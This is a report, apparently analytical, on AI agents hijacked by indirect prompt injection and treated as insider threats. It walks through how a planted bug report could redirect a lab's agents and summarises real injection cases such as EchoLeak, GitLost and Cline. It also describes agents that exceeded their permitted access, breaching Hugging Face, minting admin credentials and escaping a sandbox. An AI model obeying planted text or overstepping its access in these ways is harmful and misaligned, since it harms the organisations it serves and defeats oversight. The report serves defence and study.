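# Hijacked AI agents as insider threats

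## What an insider is and how an outsider can hijack an AI agent

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access to an organisation will use that access to harm it. The familiar cases are people, such as an intelligence officer who sells secrets or a network engineer who locks colleagues out of the system. Organisations now also give access to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read files, run commands or change systems with limited human involvement. These agents hold real credentials, and much of what they read comes from strangers. An outsider who gets the right text in front of an agent may be able to redirect, or hijack, it, and the agent then does the damage through an account the organisation set up. Whether an organisation should treat a hijacked agent as an insider, and reuse its existing measures against insiders, depends first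 on what "insider" means and how the hijacking works.

### The official definitions

In October 2011 a US executive order set up an interagency Insider Threat Task Force. The national policy that followed defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource", including personnel, facilities, information, equipment, networks and systems (Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, 2011). The insider threat is that this person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm US security. The harms listed in the policy are espionage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure, and the loss or degradation of a department's resources or capabilities.

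The definition requires only authorised access and harm, whatever the motive, so an employee who lets malware in by opening an attachment meets it as fully as a spy does. The word "degradation" means that it also covers sabotage in which nothing is stolen.

Other agencies use broader definitions. In the *insider threat* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, the harm may also fall on an organisation's operations and assets, on individuals or on other organisations. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), widens the definition of an insider to anyone who "has or had" authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, which includes former staff and people who merely understand how the organisation works.

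These definitions all describe an insider as a person. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, found the same in most of the US frameworks they reviewed. They attributed this to the frameworks' age, since the drafters had only humans to consider. Newer documents do not settle whether an AI agent can be an insider. CISA revised its main insider threat guide in September 2026, and according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers its use to deceive employees and leaves out agents. Yet CISA also helped write *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published with American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies. That guidance warns that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat".

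Practitioners often sort insiders into three types. Morey Haber, an adviser at the security vendor BeyondTrust, described them to SecureWorld as malicious, negligent and compromised. A malicious insider intends harm, a negligent one is careless with the rules, and a compromised one is someone an outsider is working through. CISA instead divides insider threats into intentional and unintentional, with further categories for collusion and third parties. It has no category for compromised insiders, and it counts an employee opening an infected attachment as an accident.

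The word "compromised" also covers two different events. An outsider may steal an employee's password and log in as the employee, or may deceive the employee into doing the damage. The access logs can look much the same in both cases. Changing the password locks out the thief, but it doesn't prevent the employee from being deceived again. AI agents can be compromised in both ways.

### What an agent is made of

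A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes an agent system as at least one such model plus "scaffolding software", which equips the model with tools to take a range of discretionary actions. For security purposes five parts matter:

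- the model, which chooses the next step;
- the instructions, meaning the deployer's standing orders and the task at hand;
- the tools, such as a search function, a file editor or a command line;
- the credentials, meaning the keys and accounts under which the tools run;
- the memory, where the agent keeps notes from one session to the next.

The parts work in a loop. The scaffolding combines the instructions, the task and any relevant notes into one long text and passes it to the model. The model returns more text, which may include a request to use a tool. If it does, the scaffolding runs the tool under the agent's account, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Any tool request the model produces is therefore carried out with the account's authority, regardless of what prompted it.

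From here on, this report uses the example of an invented AI laboratory that runs 200 copies of an operations agent, all on the same model, to keep its computing cluster busy. The agents read bug reports and research papers from outside the laboratory, diagnose failed training jobs, edit training configurations and start jobs on the cluster. A training configuration is the file that sets, among other things, which data a model learns from, in what proportions and how fast.

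The laboratory fears a quiet change to a training run. A crash gets attention within hours, but a job with slightly wrong settings may run normally for weeks, at great expense, and produce a weaker model or one with a flaw that nobody thinks to look for. A hostile state that wants to hold the laboratory back would probably prefer the quiet change.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, describe a similar threat on scientific computing clusters, the "hijacked authorized agent". Such an agent inherits its user's login tickets, keys and right to submit jobs. Because access to shared storage is usually granted by user rather than by project, the agent can also reach every project that the user can. Li and colleagues worry mainly about data theft through the agent's encrypted connection to its model provider. But a hijacked agent could also sabotage a training run without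 sending any data out, and a defence that watches only outgoing data would miss this.

### A hijacking, step by step

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows them against the wishes of those it works for. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In the direct form, the attacker puts the instructions into the prompt itself. In the indirect form, the attacker owns or supplies third-party material that the agent processes. Outsiders cannot type to the laboratory's operations agents, so only the indirect form matters here. CAISI also calls this form agent hijacking, and lists emails, websites and code repositories as places where attackers may plant the instructions.

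In the laboratory it could go like this.

1. An outsider posts a bug report about a piece of open-source software that the laboratory uses. Most of it describes a real fault. One passage is there for any AI agent that happens to read it, and asks for a particular change to a training configuration.
2. Some days later a training job fails with the error that the report describes. An operations agent searches for the error and opens the report, which is exactly its job.
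3. The scaffolding adds the report to the text that already holds the laboratory's instructions and the error log. The model receives all of it as one sequence.
4. The model produces its next step. If the attack fails, that step is an ordinary repair. If it succeeds, the step includes the outsider's change, perhaps alongside a repair that works.
5. The scaffolding carries out the edit under the agent's account. The file system checks whether this account may edit this file, and it may. The log records that an operations agent changed a configuration while fixing a failed job, which is true.
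6. If the agent saves a note about the fix, the outsider's instruction may come back in later sessions, after the original report has gone.

The outsider had no account, stole no password and broke no access rule. Every identity and permission check worked as designed. The bug report is only one possible route. On shared clusters, Li and colleagues also point to the descriptive header of a data file, temporary folders shared by several users' jobs, and tools whose output an attacker has altered. The laboratory's agents read logs and files all day, so untrusted content (any text or file that an outsider could have written or altered) can reach them even if they never open a web page.

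Step 4 is the uncertain one, because models often ignore planted instructions. Before a laboratory gives an agent access, it can measure how often the model ignores them.

### Why the model cannot simply tell the difference

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "delete" gets the same embedding whether the laboratory's engineers wrote it or a stranger did. Developers can put markers around outside text, but the markers are tokens too, and an attacker can imitate them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that inside the model there is neither data nor instruction, "only ever 'next token'".

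*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) traces this sort of confusion from the buffer overflows of the 1990s, where an attacker's data spilled into the part of memory that controls a program, to SQL injection, where text typed into a web form ended up inside a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never reads the text as a command. This works because SQL has a strict grammar, so software can determine exactly where a command ends. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

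*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that a realistic policy has to find the new instructions inside the data and then decide whether the agent should follow them. Better labelling would not remove the need for that decision. A good bug report is full of instructions, such as to change a setting or install a particular version. An operations agent that ignored them all would be safe from planted reports, but it could do little to help with repairs.

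Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned the underlying problem into a theorem. One part asks how well any detector could tell, from the model's internal numbers alone, whether a given piece came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

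where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources' distributions lie. It is 1 when they do not overlap at all and 0 when they are identical. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible detector is still wrong once in a hundred. The rest of the proof shows that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on tool use, and that a finite amount of training cannot certify good behaviour across an unlimited number of ways to encode the same content. No mechanism that works only inside such a model can therefore guarantee perfect prevention.

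Trusted and untrusted text clearly overlap in raw embeddings, since they share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume that they also overlap in the model's deeper internal states, which matter more in practice. The assumption is reasonable, but training might shrink the overlap a great deal. The theorem rules out a guarantee against attacks, but it does not set a minimum rate at which they succeed.

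It also does not apply to some designs. Pant and colleagues exempt models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate channels, models whose internal wiring blocks untrusted text from reaching control decisions, and systems in which a separate program outside the model decides which tool requests to allow. The laboratory could build that separate program today around its existing model. But the program can block only what its rules forbid. If the rules let operations agents edit training configurations and check nothing else, the program will also allow the outsider's edit.

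### What official bodies expect

David C writes that prompt injection may well never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, and in places more firmly tells security teams to treat it as a residual risk that no product will remove. David C says that marking outside text makes attacks harder, but is wary of filters that block known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. The post mentions training models to prioritize their instructions only as an area of research. David C advises teams to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks and, where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, to consider that it may be a poor use for a language model. This is one technical director's blog post, not a formal standard. Its argument also rests on the same feature of the architecture as the theorem, so the two are closer to one line of reasoning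 than to two independent findings.

The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners describes controls on what an agent reads as a partial mitigation, advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the laboratory should not have deployed its operations agents at all, or at least should not have let them edit training configurations.

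American standards-setters are still gathering evidence. In January 2026 CAISI asked developers and researchers how mature the available defences were. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new kinds of threat, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*).

### Four situations that can leave the same log entry

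Suppose the laboratory finds that an operations agent's account changed a training configuration when it should not have. Hijacking is one of several possible explanations, which differ in who directed the harm.

| Situation | Who directs the harm | Does the agent act? | How it might look in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | An outsider, usually through text the agent reads | Yes | A planted bug report leads the agent to alter a configuration |
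| Misaligned agent | No outsider; the cause is goals or habits from training | Yes | The agent switches off a slow data check so that its jobs finish sooner |
| Agent misused by its own user | A member of staff | Yes | An engineer with no right to edit a run asks the agent to do it |
| Stolen credential | Whoever holds the key | No | Someone uses the agent's key to change the file directly |

ASD's ACSC gives an example of each of the last three. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. A malicious employee might ask an agent that installs software patches to clear the firewall logs as well, and the agent would comply because its permissions allow it, even though the employee's do not. If an organisation rarely changes an agent's keys or shares them among several agents, someone who steals them can pose as the agent and bypass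 any good behaviour the model has learned.

Misalignment has so far received the most attention as an insider problem. Pistillo and colleagues base their case on it, citing experiments in which models sabotaged tasks, lied about their actions or tried to gain extra access, though they note that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to deployment. Their evidence concerns what a model may do of its own accord, not how easily an outsider can steer it. A model with no bad tendencies could still follow a planted bug report, because the laboratory deployed it to follow bug reports.

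The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Replacing a stolen key shuts out the thief, but a hijacked agent will use the new key the next time it reads the same report. Disciplining the engineer deals with misuse but doesn't correct a habit learned in training, which all 200 copies share.

Models with backdoors fit the table badly. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately built into a model, for example by tampering with its training data, and that a particular trigger sets off. CAISI lists these models separately from both hijacking through hostile data and misalignment. If an outsider put the backdoor there, an outsider directs the harm, as in a hijacking. But the instruction is in the model itself, so an investigator who searched every bug report the agent had read might find at most a harmless-looking trigger.

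## Recorded cases of hijacked agents with legitimate access

Security researchers have hijacked AI agents in several widely used products, and at least one outsider has very probably done so in a real attack. Publicly recorded demonstrations far outnumber attacks. In a demonstration, researchers work on accounts or copies of software they control, then tell the maker about the flaw. This proves that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has used the flaw to cause harm.

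### Demonstrations on deployed products

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that looks up an employee's emails and documents before it answers a question, and so has roughly the same legitimate access as the employee. Researchers at the security group Aim Labs found that one crafted email from an outsider could make Copilot send out any data it was handling at the time, without the employee clicking on anything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the email got past two of Microsoft's existing defences, a classifier trained to catch injected prompts and a filter on links.

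Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May. Microsoft says no attacker reached customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. The company has an interest in saying so, but it is also best placed to check.

GitLost, which the security firm Noma disclosed in July 2026, is closer to the laboratory's situation because the outsider's text was a bug report. GitHub, where developers store and discuss code, had launched Agentic Workflows, a service for running agents on an organisation's code repositories. Levi found in *GitLost* that an outsider with no account in the organisation could post a crafted issue (GitHub's name for a bug report or request) in a public repository and obtain data from the organisation's private ones. The agent, which had permission to read across the whole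 organisation, published the private data as a comment on the issue. Noma sells security products for AI agents, so it gains from alarming findings. Cross (2026) reports in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that no one had confirmed a real attack by early September.

ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) summarises a third demonstration, in which researchers at Zenity Labs attacked Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running company agents. They used prompt injection to get one publicly reachable agent to reveal its temporary cloud credentials. By default, those credentials allowed the holder to read, change and delete every other agent in the same account and region. The researchers could read other agents' private conversations and alter their long-term memory, so that a hijacking would persist. If the invented laboratory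 had given its 200 operations agents credentials like these, one planted bug report could have compromised agents that never opened it.

Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke agents within ten days in July 2026, each in a different way. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent and agents' stored memory.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that had passed 5 million installs by early 2026. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the issues people posted on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by opening an issue.

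Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the agent had permission to read the project's code and write to its issues, but not to change the code. It could also run commands on the temporary machine where it worked. That machine shared a cache, a store of files kept to speed up later jobs, with the nightly job that published new versions of Cline and held the project's publishing keys.

The outsider's text entered through an issue title, which the software pasted straight into the agent's prompt. The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days and described it in *Clinejection* (2026). In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, the agent ran the planted command every time. An attacker who got that far could put tampered files in the shared cache, and the nightly job would expose the keys when it loaded them.

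Khan's account, Cline's statements and a later investigation by Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, give this sequence:

- **1 January 2026:** Khan reports the flaw to Cline privately. Cline does not act on the report or on three later reminders.
- **28 January:** An unknown person opens an issue with planted instructions in its title, then closes it about five minutes later and renames it "user error".
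- **31 January to 3 February:** The nightly job fails several times in a way that Khan recognises as a sign of a tampered cache.
- **9 February:** Khan publishes the flaw. Within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and begins replacing its keys.
- **10 February:** An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working publishing keys. Khan passes this on to Cline.
- **11 February:** Cline replies that it has revoked all the old keys and found no unauthorised releases.
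- **17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time:** Someone uses a key that Cline had missed to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool on npm, a public registry of software packages.
- **17 February, 11:30 a.m.:** Cline marks that version as withdrawn, shortly after publishing a clean one.

Cline had deleted the wrong key. It then checked its work on a page that did not list the exposed key and so showed no active keys.

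The damage was small. Version 2.3.0 also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that Cline's users had not asked for, and the rest of the package matched the previous release. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower, since one machine can download a package several times. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) lists the severity as low. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs also considered the impact low, partly because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. Bargury objects that the severity was "as high as it gets". The disagreement is over whether to measure the harm the payload did or the harm that was possible, since whoever held the key could have sent malware to the same people.

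StepSecurity, an outside company that sells monitoring of software packages, flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. The npm registry had accepted the package because the key was valid. But Cline's releases normally came from an automated pipeline, with a cryptographic record linking each package to its source code. According to StepSecurity, this one came from a user account and had no such record.

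The evidence that hijacking the agent led to the key's theft is strong but circumstantial. Bargury recovered the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity and concluded with high confidence that its author had copied Khan's method from a test repository that Khan had left public. Bargury could not recover the attacker's scripts. Before the release, Khan called the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but did not claim to know. Cline's account describes what an attacker could have done but does not trace each step. Bargury thinks the culprit was probably a bug hunter proving a point, since the payload was harmless and the same account had probed another company's test repository the day before.

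On this reconstruction, the attack began with a hijacked agent and ended with the use of a stolen key. Cline had been without the agent for eight days when someone used the key on 17 February, so monitoring the agent's account that day would have revealed nothing. The shared cache points to a similar risk in the invented laboratory, where an operations agent without permission to edit a training configuration could still tamper with a run if it could write to a folder that the training job reads.

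### Takeovers through Meta's support chatbot

Hackers told the news site 404 Media that they had taken over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support chatbot to change the accounts' email addresses. The reported incidents coincided with takeovers of accounts linked to the Obama White House, the retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. If the hackers' claims are true, the chatbot had legitimate authority to change account details, and outsiders used that authority by typing requests directly to the chatbot.

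Check Point, a security vendor, argues that calling this prompt injection may miss the deeper problem, which was placing an AI system inside such a sensitive process. The argument is persuasive because support services routinely get requests to change an email address, so a filter looking for suspicious instructions might not flag one. The service needed to check that the person asking owned the account.

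### A breach that no outsider directed

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. The agents then gained wider permissions and moved through internal systems, taking tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI tools.

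When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI then said its own models had done it during testing. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model, with its GPT-5.6 Sol model also involved. The agents had obtained internet access and also used credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed.

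OpenAI says the models were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations, including one that tests whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. On that account, this was not a hijacking, because no outsider had redirected them. Hugging Face had not given the models access either, so to the company they were ordinary intruders.

Inside OpenAI, the agents looked more like insiders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems. In a separate test the same day, another model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Of the four situations in the earlier table, the misaligned agent fits best, although the goal came from OpenAI's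 test. Better screening of outside text would not have addressed the cause.

Two breaches from autumn 2026 are also easy to mistake for hijackings. WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, lost customer records to an agent that a security researcher was testing. *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, according to the researcher, the agent had escaped its isolated environment. At the German web host Mittwald, attackers compromised 56 customer projects and went unnoticed for eight days. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that they exploited a software flaw in a server that connects customers' AI assistants to their accounts, and did not need to redirect anyone's assistant.

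### How often attackers try

The available figures count planted instructions, or prompts that a filter flagged. They do not count agents that obeyed.

Google looked for planted instructions in a repository of 2 to 3 billion web pages crawled each month. In April 2026, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered this search and a report from the security vendor Forcepoint, and concluded that the web was "slowly but surely" filling with traps for agents. Google's search covered static sites such as blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media, and it could not have found an email like the one in EchoLeak. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Forcepoint sells security products and Google sells AI agents and security services.

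Check Point, which also sells protection for AI systems, recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections of indirect prompt injection between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). At such low rates, false alarms could make up much of the total. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200 would account for about half of the May figure. False alarms alone would not explain the rise unless the filter or the mix of prompts had also changed, so the trend is better evidence of attacks than the level. Neither gives the chance that a particular organisation's agent will encounter an attack or follow it.

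Other reports describe who is attempting these attacks but don't measure how often they try. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the email-security vendor Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both the human reader and any AI assistant that processes the message. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for indirect injection.

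The sender can also be an established company. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described the prompts as a measure against abuse of its services. An organisation that treats only text from unknown senders as untrusted would have missed them.

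### AI laboratories as targets

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have hijacked an AI laboratory's own agent to steal from the laboratory or sabotage its training runs. Outsiders have got into laboratories by other routes. In May 2026 attackers breached OpenAI through a poisoned software package (*OpenAI Just Got Hit by a Supply Chain Attack*). In October AI agents reportedly reached Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Bot Mutiny mentions a report by the security firm CrowdStrike that a China-linked group had used AI agents in its intrusions. Those agents were the attackers' own tools, so the report does not show that the group could take over a victim's agent.

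The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has happened. The Cline attack was discovered in a public registry that outside companies monitor, and Bargury could reconstruct it because an archive had kept the deleted issue. No outsiders monitor a laboratory's training configurations, so if a hijacked operations agent changed one under its own account, only the laboratory could notice, and it might not publish what it found.

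The successes against public products also don't show how likely an attack on a laboratory would be to succeed. Cline's agent, its instructions and its list of tools were all in a public repository, so Khan could rehearse the attack on an exact copy, and the later attacker could reuse Khan's work. A state attacking the hypothetical laboratory would first have to learn or guess which model the operations agents use, what their instructions say and which bug reports they are likely to open, though a human spy inside the laboratory could supply all of this.

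## Deciding whether a hijacked agent is an insider

When a laboratory finds an unexplained change in a training configuration, it has to assign the case to a team. Insider-risk staff would ask who had access and whether anyone had been behaving oddly. The team that manages accounts would replace the agent's keys, and engineers would look for how a stranger's text reached the agent. Each group works from a different threat model, meaning an assumption about who might attack, how, and with what access. The choice of threat model affects which evidence the laboratory collects first and how it sets up its agents before an incident.

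Many companies already use the insider label. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security vendor Trellix that found insider risk from AI agents at 95% of companies. But calling an agent an insider does not settle which measures will work on it, and the label carries assumptions about motive and loyalty that may not fit software.

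### The argument for yes

Personnel security is an organisation's defence against harm from the people it trusts. Martin and Mercer (2025) extend it to AI in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*. Martin is a former head of the UK government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways", and write that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

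A hijacked agent fits Martin and Mercer's definition, even though the word "betrays" seems to require a traitor. They define trust as a state of mind in whoever extends it, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good behaviour. The laboratory can therefore trust its operations agents whatever does or doesn't go on inside them. Martin and Mercer also allow for unwitting insiders, and they mention an outside actor injecting prompts as one way that a deployed AI system could become harmful.

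Pistillo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from US government policy. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI models now have authorised access to sensitive systems. The US Department of War runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has passed 1.3 million users.
2. Models can take harmful actions that their deployers did not intend, such as leaking information or sabotaging a task.
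3. Insider risk consists of those two elements, access and harmful action, with or without malice. The risk from AI is therefore "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people.
4. Most insider policies refer to "a person", so existing programmes may miss AI models. An agency that monitors its staff but not its models could face a higher risk from the models.

Pistillo and colleagues were considering misaligned models, so each step needs checking for agents hijacked by an outsider. Step 1 is unaffected. The evidence for step 2 is, if anything, stronger for hijacking, because the Cline attack very probably happened to a real project. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also cites tests of coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, in which 50% to 80% of attacks succeeded. Those tests date from April 2026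 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current agents.

Step 3 holds at the moment of harm, when a hijacked agent and a bribed engineer can leave the same log entry, but it is less convincing before and after. The engineer may have hidden the arrangement for months and will still be working for the other side tomorrow. The agent may have done honest work until it opened one bug report, and it may return to honest work in its next session if it saved no notes from this one.

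Step 4 changes the most. A security team that looks for attackers could easily overlook a misaligned model, because no attacker is involved. A hijacking does involve an attacker, and ordinary cybersecurity policies already cover outsiders who exploit software. If a hijacking is missed, the likelier reason is that insider-risk staff regard the agent as software and leave it to the security team, whose tools show only an authorised account doing authorised work.

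The remedies also need adjusting. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that hold even if a model evades both. The tests would have to cover what an agent does after reading hostile text as well as what it does of its own accord. Pistillo and colleagues also want organisations to define the behaviours that disqualify a model from access. After a hijacking, the laboratory could not sensibly disqualify one copy and keep the other 199, since any of the others might have followed the same report.

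Chu's survey defines an "agentic insider threat" as a misaligned agent with no outside adversary, which excludes hijacked agents. Chu argues that the most dangerous human insiders are people who have absorbed a subtly wrong version of their organisation's goals, not people under an outsider's pressure. Martin and Mercer argue instead that the insiders who could do the most harm are those whom a capable outside actor, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs. Neither side gives figures. Martin and Mercer's view seems the better guide for a laboratory worried about sabotage by a state, because a state can direct a hijacked agent at the most important training run, whereas a misaligned agent might cut corners on any job.

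### How the agent compares with a spy

Martin and Mercer propose comparing human and AI insiders on a common set of traits. They take five from an analysis of known human cases and add vulnerability, physicality and accountability. The table applies all eight to a hijacked operations agent, with a judgment of how closely the agent resembles a human spy working for a foreign state.

| Trait | What it covers | Hijacked operations agent | Resemblance to a spy |
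|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Whether the insider knowingly does something illicit and harmful | The outsider does; the agent is closer to an employee who has fallen for a trick | Weak |
| External influence | How far an outsider directs the harmful acts | Almost entirely, while the planted text affects its work | Strong |
| Covertness | How hard the acts are to detect | The edit looks like a routine repair, though the agent may do nothing to hide it | Partial |
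| Timing | When the tendency to do harm begins | After deployment, on reading the text; it may end with the session | Partial |
| Access | How much the insider can legitimately reach | Whatever its own account can reach on the cluster | Strong |
| Vulnerability | What a manipulator can exploit | Its readiness to follow instructions, where a person might have debts or a grievance | Partial |
| Physicality | Ability to act on physical objects | None directly, though changing a configuration requires none | Weak |
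| Accountability | Whether the insider can face consequences | No penalty would affect it | Weak |

Intentionality is awkward to score. Martin and Mercer suggest equating a language model's intent with its design or its instructions. A hijacking adds the outsider's text to those instructions, so the agent would have both the laboratory's intent and the outsider's. It is simpler to say that the intent is the outsider's.

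A hijacking can be covert even when the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Martin and Mercer expect covertness and intentionality to go together, because hiding something usually involves deceiving someone. But the outsider can choose a change that looks routine, and the agent can then report truthfully that it made the change. Staff who look for signs of concealment, such as deleted logs, might find none.

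Martin and Mercer cite research suggesting that models tuned to follow instructions tend to be easier to manipulate. The laboratory wants agents that follow instructions well, so it can't simply screen out this vulnerability the way an employer might turn down an applicant with large gambling debts.

Martin and Mercer note that the traits overlap, so counting the matches would not give a meaningful score, but it is still useful to see which traits match. The agent most resembles a spy in its access and in the direction it takes from outsiders, which largely determine how much damage it can do. It differs most in intentionality and accountability, which employers rely on when they look for signs of disloyalty or warn staff about the consequences.

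### The confused deputy

The best-known alternative to the insider model comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Anyone using Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there.

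That directory also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write there. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler "serves two masters", Hardy writes, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for each file.

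Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. Users who wanted debugging output would have to supply a capability for the destination file, not just its name, and this user had none for the billing records.

The operations agent is in a similar position. The laboratory gives it the authority to edit configurations, and whoever wrote the bug report suggests which setting to change. A laboratory that adopts this model has no more reason to ask whether its agent is loyal than Tymshare had to ask that about its compiler.

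*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea by separating two records. One shows who passed authority to whom, from the human user through the organisation and the agent to the tool. The other shows where each piece of content came from and where it can go. A bug tracker belongs in both, because it is a tool the agent may use and also a source of strangers' text. In the laboratory, the file system uses only the record of authority, and nothing checks whose text led to the edit.

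The analogy with the compiler has limits, though. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a narrower, formal definition. If R is the set of permitted pairs of parties and resources, a confused deputy attack occurs when

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

Here the user is the authenticated person who started the task. In the example given, an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent that has access to list everyone's salary.

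The planted bug report does not meet this definition if the engineer who started the agent is allowed to edit the configuration. The natural fix under the formal definition is to make the agent act with its user's permissions, but an agent with the engineer's permissions could still make the outsider's edit. For the definition to cover hijacking, "user" would have to mean whoever wrote the text that led to the action, and the laboratory would need some way to trace the text to its writer.

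*Silent Egress* (2026) identifies a further difference. In the traditional problem, it is unclear which party the deputy is serving, whereas an agent may misunderstand what its legitimate user wanted. Tymshare's programmers knew in advance that the compiler had two reasons to write files, so they could in principle attach a capability to each. An operations agent decides what to do from what it reads, including the outsider's text. If a repair requires a configuration change, the agent needs a capability to make one, and the outsider can still influence what it writes.

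For this reason David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, for which Hardy's complete cure is not available. The confused deputy model is still useful because it draws attention to the authority an agent has when it acts on someone else's words.

### Accounts, code and inherited risks

Security teams have three other familiar ways to classify the problem. One is to treat the agent as a compromised account, since they already know how to lock an account, replace its keys and trace its recent activity. David C supports part of this approach by rating the impact of prompt injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. That is a sensible basis for estimating damage, even if a particular attacker achieves much less.

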